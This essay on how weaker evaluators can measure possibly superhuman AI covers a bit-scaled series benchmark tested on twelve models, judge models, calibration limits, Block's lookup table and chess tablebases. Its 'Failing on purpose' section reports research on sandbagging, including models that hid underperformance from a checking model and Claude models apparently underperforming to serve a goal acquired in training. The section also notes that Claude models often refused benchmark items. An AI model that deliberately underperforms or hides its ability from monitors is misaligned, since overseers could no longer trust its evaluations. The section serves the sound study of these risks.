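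One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the name of a month spelled backwards and cut to three letters, followed by the month's number. Without a hint, the reference model Qwen3-14B looked for arithmetic differences between the letters and failed. The hint "nth month" was not enough, but with "Month names reversed" the model gave the next 20 terms correctly. The item's difficulty is 50.3 bits, the sum of 39.5 bits for that hint and 10.8 for the base-2 logarithm of the 1,792 tokens the model wrote.

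Each item has to pass several stages:

1. A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule on a given theme, with a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform.
2. The same model, given only the rule, repeatedly works out the series. The item goes forward if the results agree.
3. Gemini writes shorter versions of the rule, and rival rules that fit the start of the series but continue it differently. Simple rivals, such as repeating the terms already shown, join the list automatically. The item is unquestionable if every rival costs clearly more than the cheapest correct rule.
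4. The reference model has to continue the series correctly with the help of a hint or the whole rule. If it can, the item is *certified*.

The margin in stage 3 is the number of bits needed to add an exception to a rule. Without it, "month names reversed, except that the sixth term is banana" would count as a serious rival. For the months item, the shortest full rule took 128.3 bits and the margin was 20.6, so any rival of up to 148.9 bits would have blocked the item. The shortest rival took 159.5 bits, so five terms were enough. If a rival blocks an item, the makers show more terms, up to 60.

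The hardest items have long rules. In one, each term is a snooker ball followed by a number. The fourth ball is brown, worth 4 points. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, whose square is 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71, which the rule would halve if it were even, so the fourth term is "brown 71". Qwen3-14B could continue this series only when it had the whole rule, and the difficulty came to 303 bits. Following such a rule is only tedious, but finding it from the terms may be beyond any current system, so a weak model can confirm the answer to a question it could never solve.

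### What happened when twelve models took the test

Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent results, 71 of these were unquestionable with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, and 51 were certified. Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5 nano, four Claude models, four Gemini models and two small open models. Each model had three attempts at every item and had to give the next five terms correctly.

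| Difficulty in bits | Items | Average success, all twelve models | Average success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The Spearman correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.87 to −0.67. The difficulty figures used no results from the twelve models, so they predicted the models' success, which item response theory could not have done for new items.

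A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results falls to 50%. The resulting ranking correlated at +0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, across the ten models in both.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve models. Its fitted success rate drops below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supraintelligence window", where the test could still measure models stronger than today's. The window contains only ten items, and only one of them is above 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the window is sparse and its edges are uncertain.

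Failures may also reflect the conditions of the test. Three of the Claude models often refused to answer, perhaps because the series resembled attempts to get round their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused questions to another model, and about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1 seem to have come from a substitute model. He counted any remaining refusals and any answers cut off by the token limit as failures. Leaving out the missing Claude answers did not change the main correlation.

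### Do more bits mean a harder problem?

The work of a blind search grows exponentially with each bit added, which is why Hernández-Orallo argues that bits provide a well-founded scale for AI progress. The models' work does not grow this way. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate reaches 50% at about 160 bits. A blind search for a rule at that level could take up to 2^160 steps, or about 10^48, yet the model found half of the rules within a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its success rate fell only from two thirds to one third between 129 and 190 bits, a range over which blind search becomes about 2 × 10^18 times longer. The model evidently uses clues in the series to avoid most of the search.

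Difficulty therefore depends heavily on how much the visible terms reveal about the rule. For 16 items, seeing the start of the series reduced the number of bits needed to describe the rule by less than a tenth, and the models averaged 22% on these. They averaged 86% on the 15 items that Qwen3-14B could continue without a hint. A series generated by a good cipher would be an extreme case. Its rule might be short, but its terms would look random, so the item would be far harder than others with the same bit count. No such item can be certified at present, because the reference model cannot carry out a cipher.

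The opposite error is more common. The published difficulty is the lowest bit count among the hints that the makers tried and found to work, so it is only an upper bound on the true Kt. For the months item, they never tried "Months reversed", which would have been 1.5 bits lower and would probably have worked. Two of the ten items above 190 bits have such high figures because their descriptions spell out lists such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two on 78% and 61% of their attempts. A high figure therefore does not guarantee that an item is hard, and if nobody has solved the item, there are no results to check the figure against.

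The number of characters in Gemini's original rule is a much simpler measure than Kt, and it predicted success nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.68 compared with −0.79. Leaving the running time out of Kt changed its correlation only to −0.78. With 51 items, Hernández-Orallo could not show that Kt was better than several other complexity measures he tried. Kt had a clearer advantage among the harder half of the items, where its correlation with the six strongest models' success was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule. He keeps the running time for theoretical reasons and because it may matter more when models reason for billions of tokens.

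### A different reference model

In theory, changing the computer changes an output's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two computers. According to *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the same holds for Kt if the computers can also simulate each other fast enough. But the constant can be large, and it matters a lot for short items. The months item takes 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because the other two needed the whole rule.

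The choice of reference model matters much less for comparing models. The rankings from the three reference models correlated with each other at 0.92 to 0.99, and the abilities were roughly proportional. For example, Qwen3-8B gave figures about 1.46 times those from Qwen3-14B. An evaluator could therefore convert one scale into another by multiplying by a constant.

That does not help at the top of the scale, where only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference model, the window above GPT-5.6 Sol runs only from 178 to 187 bits, and with Qwen3-8B it disappears. A window of 190 bits therefore comes from only one reference model. Hernández-Orallo suggests using a series of reference models to cover different parts of the scale, which would at least show whether other models give similar results for the hardest items.

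### When the examinee finds a better rule

A test's makers can rule out only the alternative continuations they think of. After the test, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 items had a simpler continuation than the intended one. One began with "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the nursery rhyme. Removing the three items strengthened the correlation to −0.84. Another item, certified only by Phi-4-reasoning, had an arithmetic mistake in 15 of its terms.

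He noticed the faulty items partly because several models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. This would not work if only one examinee could see the simpler rule. The test would then mark down a superhuman system for finding a better rule than the test's makers had. A possible remedy is to ask for the rule as well as the next five terms. The makers could have the reference model follow the rule, check that it fits the series, and compare its complexity with that of their own rule. A simpler rule that fits would show that the answer key was wrong, and a weak model could confirm it.

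No people took C-test ONE, so nobody knows where the best humans would score on its scale. A future model might solve every item up to 300 bits, far ahead of the twelve models tested, but calling it superhuman would still require a human baseline. That baseline could depend on how people are tested, since they might do badly on the snooker item under exam conditions and much better with a computer and a week to work on it.

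### Patterns, planning and science

Even a reliable score would measure only the ability to continue series. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) rejected chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence because they are specific tasks, and the same objection applies to series. AlphaZero could not take C-test ONE, because it does not read text. The correlation with Epoch's index suggests that series measure something broader in language models. But the correlation comes from ten models, and newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any demanding test might produce a similar one.

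Hernández-Orallo accepts that using only series is a limitation and suggests small games as the next step. The difficulty of a game would then depend on the fewest resources a strategy needs to play it well, not on the length of its rules. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but playing it well is hard. The makers could still check a strategy they don't understand by running it and looking at the score. But they would first have to find good strategies, which is harder than inventing a rule for a series and writing out its terms.

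The argument for a link with science is that scientists also solve inverse problems. Hernández-Orallo quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that geologists and astronomers have to work out what is really there from how it appears. But scientists also choose which observations to make, their data contain errors, and they cannot assume that somebody has removed every rival explanation of similar simplicity. C-test ONE always has a rule to find because Gemini put it there. Unsolved questions such as those in UQ are closer to research because the answer may be new to everyone, but for the same reason nobody can say in advance how hard they are.

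## What can a weaker evaluator never establish?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed most of the hardest items on C-test ONE, and three of the Claude models often refused to answer. Neither fact shows what these models could do with more time, other instructions or better tools. A correct solution to a hard item does show that the system can solve it, once the evaluator has ruled out luck and cheating. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) make the general point that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what an AI system can do, but not upper bounds.

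Repeating the test does not remove this asymmetry. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its success rate under those conditions is probably very low, but it could be much higher under other conditions. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

A weaker evaluator can more easily show that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Showing that a system is superhuman is therefore easier than showing that it is not, or that it cannot do something dangerous. Claims that an ability is absent are secure only where a proof or a law of nature sets the limit, as with predicting the tosses of a fair coin.

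### Failing on purpose

A capable system may fail a test because of poor elicitation or because it is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises several experiments on sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that training can make a model roughly match the scores of a weaker one. Chloe Li and colleagues had a second model check for sandbagging in the reasoning and answers of models that had successfully underperformed. It missed 2–6% of these cases when the models had not been told about the check, and 16–36% when they had.

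In most of these experiments, researchers had told or trained the models to underperform, so the results show that sandbagging is possible but don't show how common it is. Some evidence suggests that models may also do it without instructions. Alexander Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that two Claude models appeared to underperform to serve a goal they had acquired in training.

Evaluators can sometimes recover a hidden ability by altering the model, for instance by training it briefly on good answers. Success gives them a new lower bound on what the model can do, but failure doesn't show that the ability is absent, because it may still be hidden.

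### Distinctions the evaluator cannot draw

Mahran traces the asymmetry to the evaluator's own limits. The theory starts from the idea that anyone who cannot tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way. Suppose the inputs are four solutions to an exam question, a smaller version of Mahran's own example:

| Solution | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | valid |
| B | 3 | flawed |
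| C | 8 | valid |
| D | 8 | flawed |

The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into two groups, A with B and C with D. The examinee also reads the reasoning and can tell all four apart.

In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the evaluator sends a solution, and the examinee passes if it returns something that looks the same to the evaluator. If the evaluator cannot tell A from B, or C from D, the examinee can pass every time by returning A for A or B, and C for C or D. Another examinee that cannot follow the reasoning at all could give the same replies.

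There are 15 ways to sort four inputs into groups. If the examinee passes on all four solutions, the evaluator can rule out the 11 that group an input whose answer is 3 with one whose answer is 8. That leaves the evaluator's own grouping and three finer ones, and the evaluator cannot tell which is the examinee's. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator could grade would reveal more about which inputs the examinee can distinguish.

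An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 has to give A and C the same reply, so it fails on one of them. But it may still spot flawed reasoning that the evaluator cannot. An examinee that sees everything may also fail on purpose. If the evaluator treated every failure as a sign of sandbagging, it would accuse every honest but weak examinee and miss a capable one that imitated the evaluator's own level.

Adding a second evaluator who reads only the reasoning would let the two together tell all four solutions apart, so a cooperative examinee could show that it follows the reasoning. An examinee that keeps returning A for B and C for D would fail, but so would one that really cannot follow the reasoning. No evaluator who sees only behaviour, however capable, can distinguish two examinees that behave identically. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks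 an ability must be assuming that the model cooperated.

The theory comes from a single-author preprint, and its predictions are still untested. It may also understate how hard concealment is. The proof shows only that suitable replies exist, but to give them the examinee must know how a weaker system would behave and be able to reproduce that behaviour.

A more important limitation is that the theory concerns discrimination, not competence. A system must tell two problems apart to give each its own answer, but both answers can still be wrong. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. Mahran accepts that a system able to copy its prompt already has the finest possible discrimination, so its wrong answers are failures of competence.

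For the same reason, the theory does not rule out a weaker evaluator recognising superior competence. Anyone who can read digits can tell 1,022,117 from every other number. A system that finds the number's factors has a better method rather than sharper perception, and the evaluator can confirm the result by multiplying.

### Calibration without true labels

A model's *calibration error* is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Knowing it would help an evaluator judge how far to trust answers that nobody can check. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that no method can guarantee a useful estimate of calibration error without known correct answers.

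Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 0 if 900 answers are right and 0.9 if all are wrong. An evaluator without an answer key sees the same questions, answers and confidence levels in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate. The safest estimate is 0.45, which is off by 0.45 either way. If the model's confidence is always 100%, the calibration error could be 0 or 1, so the safest estimate is off by 0.5, which is Wang's general worst case. Asking more questions or using a more capable judge that sees only the same information does not reduce this error.

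The proof in *The Verification Tax* assumes that the correct answers can change while everything the judge sees stays the same. That is reasonable for questions about the outside world, where a judge's beliefs may be false, but it is impossible in arithmetic, where a judge that can multiply can work out the answers itself. The paper is a preprint by one author, but this part of the argument is short enough to check by hand.

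Ranking models requires less information than measuring their errors. If a judge overrates every model by 10 points, all its scores are wrong but the order is right. The evaluator still has to assume that the judge's bias is similar for every model. In the worst case, ranking also fails, because an evaluator without labels cannot know which of two models is right when they disagree.

A model's confidence can help rank its answers. Wang tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that they tended to be right more often when they were more confident, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Wang also reports that confidence usually did not correlate significantly with the size of the calibration gap (in 80% of cases according to the abstract, but 89% according to a later section). This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the reported p-values imply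 that some correlations come from only three to five data points.

Even with true labels, calibration is harder to measure than accuracy. By Wang's formula, halving the uncertainty in a calibration estimate takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for accuracy. A set of labels large enough to show that two models differ in accuracy may therefore be too small to show which is better calibrated.

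Unlabelled methods can escape the worst case by making assumptions about the judge. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it approves 76% of a model's answers overall. If *A* is the model's accuracy, then

0.9*A* + 0.2(1 − *A*) = 0.76

so *A* is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds error rates of this kind into its estimates. The result is only as good as the assumed rates. If the judge really approves 40% of wrong answers, the model's accuracy is 72%. Rates measured on older models may also be wrong for a stronger one whose mistakes are more convincing.

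Access to the model's internal workings helps only if it narrows down how the model could be miscalibrated. For example, if an evaluator knew that a model was overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level, they could estimate that amount from a modest number of true labels. Contradictions and concrete proofs of error require no labels, but they can only show that some answers are wrong, not that the rest are right.

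### How much can a model judge save?

Evaluators who have a few true labels often combine them with many verdicts from a language model. Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 answers and approves 80% of them. On another 100 answers, the judge approves 82 and experts approve 75. The judge's approval rate therefore seems 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 73%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much such methods can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then *n* expert labels combined with any number of judge verdicts are worth at most

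*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

expert labels on their own. They prove that *ρ*² is at most ½ if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. So 500 expert labels can never be worth more than 1,000, even if the judge marks a billion answers.

The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. The value of the judge depends on where its ten mistakes fall:

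| The judge's mistakes per 100 answers | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| Approves all ten wrong answers | 100 |
| Approves five wrong answers and rejects five right ones | about 125 |
| Rejects ten right answers | 180 |

A judge that approves everything will agree with experts 90% of the time if the experts approve 90% of cases, but its approval provides no information. The high agreement rates that developers often cite in support of a judge can therefore be misleading.

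On MMLU and a test of chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that the judges' yes-or-no verdicts at most doubled the value of the true labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judges give probabilities instead helped a little.

Without correction, a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 70 they both get right and the 20 they both get wrong. B agrees on only 80, so the better model gets the lower score when the judge's answers are used as the key. Riis predicted the same effect when he objected to using Crafty to judge chess champions.

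The limit applies to human judges as well as to models, but it assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is easier, the savings can be larger. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the examinee, for example, the limit rises from two to four times the number of expert labels. Judging can be much easier than answering, since GPT-3.5 usually judged critiques correctly even though it could answer few of the questions itself.

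An evaluator who only wants to compare two versions of a model can also save labels by skipping the questions that both versions answer identically. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 questions, the difference in their accuracy depends entirely on the other 50. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this idea and uses a judge model to suggest which disagreements to label. A bad judge may waste labels but cannot invalidate the result, because the final comparison uses only true labels.

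Choosing questions carefully helps much less when the judge's own verdicts determine the ranking. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), when the analysis ignored the judge's bias, better-chosen comparisons raised the share of top models it identified from 50% to only 51%.

All these results concern how many true labels an evaluator needs, not whether evaluation is possible. With enough labels, an evaluator can measure any model's accuracy. For superhuman systems, there may be nobody to supply them, and a method that doubles the value of each label doesn't help when there are none.

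### Is superintelligence undecidable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They appeal to *Rice's theorem*, which concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

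They treat "displays superintelligence" as such a property. The argument would go like this:

1. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program is superintelligent.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T first and then, if T ever finishes, behaves like a known superintelligence.
3. The new program is superintelligent if T finishes. If T runs for ever, the new program never does anything intelligent.
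4. The procedure could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but an evaluator usually has a particular program to judge. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people can predict whether some programs will finish, but argue that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could design one that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

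Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as intelligence.

A claim of superhuman capability is easier to test because it concerns performance under stated conditions, including a time limit. An evaluator can test whether a program can win 90 of 100 games against a given opponent, with two hours per game, by having them play. If the program is still running T when its time is up, it loses, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether T would ever have finished.

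The same theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program adds correctly, but people still have good reason to trust their calculators. A finite test cannot show how a program will behave on every untested input. KataGo's hidden weakness had already demonstrated this, so the point does not depend on computability theory.

### Could anyone recognise an uninterpretable intelligence?

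The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can attribute thoughts only to something we can interpret. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered beings whose language nobody could translate into ours, and argued that any evidence that we could not interpret their behaviour would also be evidence that it was not speech.

His reason was that beliefs depend on other beliefs. To think that a cloud is passing in front of the sun, a person needs many other beliefs about clouds and the sun. An interpreter can therefore identify one belief only by attributing many others, and has to assume that most of them are true. If a system seemed to share none of our beliefs, the interpreter would have no basis for identifying any of its beliefs.

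This suggests that we could not recognise a fully uninterpretable intelligence, and perhaps that none could exist. Thomas Nagel rejected the second conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand much of what other adults think, but those thoughts would still exist. Similarly, there might be minds whose thoughts we could never understand.

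Nagel's imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine could still notice that other adults kept beating them at draughts. Recognising a capability takes far less interpretation than Davidson required for attributing beliefs. For example, an evaluator can count AlphaZero's wins without deciding whether it has any thoughts about the black king. The evaluator only needs a known goal, such as winning. It need not be the system's own goal, provided that the evaluator has a standard of success and the system meets it too often for luck to explain. People can see that a pocket calculator gives the right product even though it has no goal of its own.

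A weaker evaluator cannot establish that a machine is superhuman without a standard for what counts as success. Suppose a machine prints long lists of numbers that serve no known purpose. Regular patterns might show that the lists are not random, but the evaluator could not count successes or judge how hard they were to achieve. The machine might be superhuman at something without anyone being able to tell. If somebody then noticed that each list gave the prime factors of a 600-digit number printed above it, the evidence of superhuman ability would be overwhelming, even if nobody understood the machine's method.

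## Does it matter how the system succeeds?

A machine that printed the prime factors of 600-digit numbers might have found a new method, or it might have looked up the answers in a list that somebody made by multiplying primes. Under the process criterion, this difference matters. Hartston (1997), in *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step*, defended that view just before Deep Blue and Kasparov played their deciding game, arguing that intelligence lies in how someone tackles a problem, not only in the quality of the answer. Someone multiplying 99 by 99 may notice that 99 is one less than 100 and work out 10,000 − 200 + 1. Hartston calls this approach intelligent even if a slip leads to the wrong answer, whereas routine long multiplication gives 9,801 without any intelligence. Kasparov later took a similar view of the machine that beat him, writing in *The Chess Master and the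 Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

Neither of them shows that a mechanical method cannot be intelligent. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the best-known argument that some methods cannot be intelligent.

### A conversation from a table

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges may be gullible or prejudiced, so he considers a stricter standard. A system meets it if it is able to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones that nobody happens to make. He then describes a machine that would meet this standard for an hour-long conversation:

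1. A large team lists every remark that could open the conversation and writes a sensible reply to each.
2. For each of those replies, the team lists every remark that could come next and writes a reply to that.
3. The team continues until its table covers every conversation that someone could type in an hour.
4. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply.

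To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then converse as well as she does, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one a programmer had thought of. He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

Block does not require machines to think as people do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently, if they talked, traded and wrote journal articles as we do. His argument rules out at least one way of producing replies and leaves the others open. He admits he cannot say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a "richness" of processing that may have to do with learning and solving problems.

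He also gives a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own intelligence, because the grandmasters are really playing each other. A defender of the outcome criterion can handle this case by changing the test. Jones will always score exactly one point out of two, since a win on one board is a loss on the other, and he will play badly once he has to face a single grandmaster. The machine with the table is harder to expose, because its programmers do their work before the test begins.

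No such table could exist. Suppose the judge types only 20 remarks in the hour and chooses each from just 10,000 possibilities. The judge's side of the conversation can then go 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different ways, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This does not refute Block, whose claim is about what intelligence is and needs only a machine that is possible in principle. But it matters a great deal to someone judging a real machine, as Stuart Shieber pointed out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). A machine that fits inside the universe can store replies to only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, and an unpredictable judge will almost certainly stray outside that fraction. If the machine still answers sensibly, it must have a more general way of producing replies. As with the colour-blind evaluator and the two balls, the evidence is statistical,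 but it can be as strong as anyone likes.

Shieber's argument depends on the judge being unpredictable. A language model could easily pass a published benchmark of 500 questions by storing the 500 answers.

### Chess endings played from a table

In chess endings, there are few enough positions for a complete table to exist. With a king and queen against a king, there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements of the pieces, if one ignores rotations and mirror images. Each extra piece multiplies the number by about 60. An *endgame tablebase* gives the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from checkmate:

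1. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the positions that are already checkmate.
3. It marks as won every position from which the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks as lost every position in which all the player's legal moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
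5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. All the remaining positions are draws.

The computer also records how many moves each win takes. To play from the table, a program looks up the positions it could move to and picks the one with the best entry. Neither building the table nor playing from it uses any chess strategy.

Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The table for the roughly 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces takes up 18.4 terabytes compressed. Nobody has completed the eight-piece set, but Lichess' *Op1* announced a partial version that anyone can consult or download.

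Some of the wins are very long, such as one described in ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002), where White, with a rook and knight against two knights, needs 262 moves to give checkmate. On 11 of the first 14 turns, White has only one move that keeps the win. If the black king started one square away, on a1 instead of b1, the win would take 121 moves, and if it started on c1, the game would be a draw. White sometimes seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, and according to the article, it is quite likely that nobody will ever understand the point of them.

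The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. The first few lead to the promotion of a pawn, and the hard part comes afterwards. Researchers who want to leave out such preliminaries count the moves only until the next capture or promotion, or until mate if that comes sooner. By this measure, Krabbé's *An ultimate Steel King* (2006) reported a seven-piece win that takes 517 moves, and ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the record as 584, for an ending with eight pieces and no pawns. Researchers may find a longer win when the eight-piece tables are complete.

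Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, says a grandmaster understands the moves in the long six-piece wins no better than someone who learned chess the day before. He describes the play as "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful" in a 330-move win with seven pieces, during which White's only knight stays on the same square for 76 moves.

### Is the table superhuman?

An endgame tablebase is superhuman in the endings it covers. The way it is built guarantees that no player can do better, so we only need to show that the best humans do worse. There is good evidence of this even for queen against rook, one of the simplest endings. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, the US champion, tried to win it against Ken Thompson's database and failed to do so within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the 50th move.

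The tables can also improve on strong engines. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a position in which only one move wins for Black. An engine with access to the six-piece tables found the move within a minute, but rated Black only slightly better.

Any claim about a system's capability needs stated conditions, including a claim about a tablebase. Under the usual rules, a player may claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the 262-move win, White exceeds this limit five times, so Black could claim a draw in a tournament game even though White plays perfectly by the table. Only some tables take the rule into account. Tables also don't help a player set traps. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw has the same entry, while a grandmaster would choose the one most likely to confuse the opponent. Against amateurs,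 the grandmaster might therefore win more of these games than the table. The table is superhuman at choosing moves that preserve the best possible result, but not necessarily at scoring points.

Block would presumably say that a tablebase has no more intelligence than his talking machine. It could still be called superhuman, because by "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. But while he says the talking machine's jokes are its programmers' jokes, nobody had thought of the moves in the 262-move win before the computer found them. The tablebase's programmers, many of whom would lose to a decent club player, wrote a procedure for finding the moves. So a lookup table can hold the results of a calculation too long for any person to do, rather than a record of somebody else's skill.

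### Skill that can be bought

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a different reason to look beyond success. Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. The skill then reveals little about the system's ability to deal with anything new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula averages the following quantity over the tasks:

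generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system already knows about the task at the start, and *experience* is the information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the final solution goes beyond what the training showed. Chollet defines all three using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, but the formula still gives clear results in extreme cases. A complete tablebase already contains every position it could be given, so its generalisation difficulty is zero and it scores zero however well it plays.

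AlphaZero would get a positive but unimpressive score. It played 44 million games against itself while learning chess. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about a 300th as many, and the best people get remarkably close to perfect play with that amount of practice. People do have a head start, since they learn chess with an evolved brain and an adult's experience of planning and competing. Chollet counts these as priors, though nobody knows how to measure them.

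The argument refutes the inference from skill at one task to general intelligence, but it does not show that skill gained through extensive data or computation is any less of a skill. Someone who wants the right move in an endgame has no reason to prefer a system that learned from fewer examples. Learning efficiency becomes important when the task changes. If the knight moved three squares forward instead of two, the old tablebase would be useless, and producing a new one would take weeks of computing time. A grandmaster could start playing the new game within minutes, though badly at first.

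An evaluator can observe that difference without knowing how either of them works. Chollet's paper introduced the first ARC puzzle benchmark for this purpose, and ARC-AGI-3 also serves it by counting actions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so evaluators usually can't calculate the formula's denominator, but they can use these benchmarks instead. Chollet's argument is therefore mainly about which outcomes to measure. It supports examining how a system acquired its skill much more than it supports examining the system's internal workings.

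### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Success on a stated task may be enough to show a capability, but people also have to decide whether to rely on the next answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know every element that matters for justifying its result. The opacity is *essential* if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. A climate model may carry out more steps in a second than a scientist could check in a lifetime.

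In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that essential opacity does not prevent justified belief. They build on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Under their version, *computational reliabilism*, someone is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, and they name four kinds of evidence for reliability. These kinds of evidence fit endgame tablebases very well, but they fit systems that surpass all experts less well.

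| Evidence of reliability | Endgame tablebase | System beyond all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | a second program checks that each entry agrees with the entries one move away | possible where someone can check the answers |
| Robustness | different programmers have built tables with separate programs | different models may share the same errors |
| History of successes and failures | decades of use by players and engines | available once outcomes are known |
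| Expert knowledge | programmers understand exactly how the table was made | developers understand the training better than what the system learned |

The tablebase also shows that people can trust a move without understanding it if they understand how the table was built. Nobody can say why White's king has to go to e6 on the first move of the 262-move win, but anyone who follows the five steps can see why the table must be right about it. With a neural network, people may understand neither its choices nor why it should be reliable, and then they have to rely mostly on its track record.

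Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) describes a well-known problem for reliabilism: any single belief results from many types of process at once, and some are more reliable than others. Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 95% of patients overall, but for only 60% of the one in twenty whose images come from a new scanner. A patient scanned on the new machine should care about the 60%. But if nobody suspects the scanner matters, nobody will calculate that figure, and the 95% will seem an excellent reason to trust the system. Similarly, KataGo's overall record at Go was superb, and its weakness in games with large rings became clear only when someone considered those games separately.

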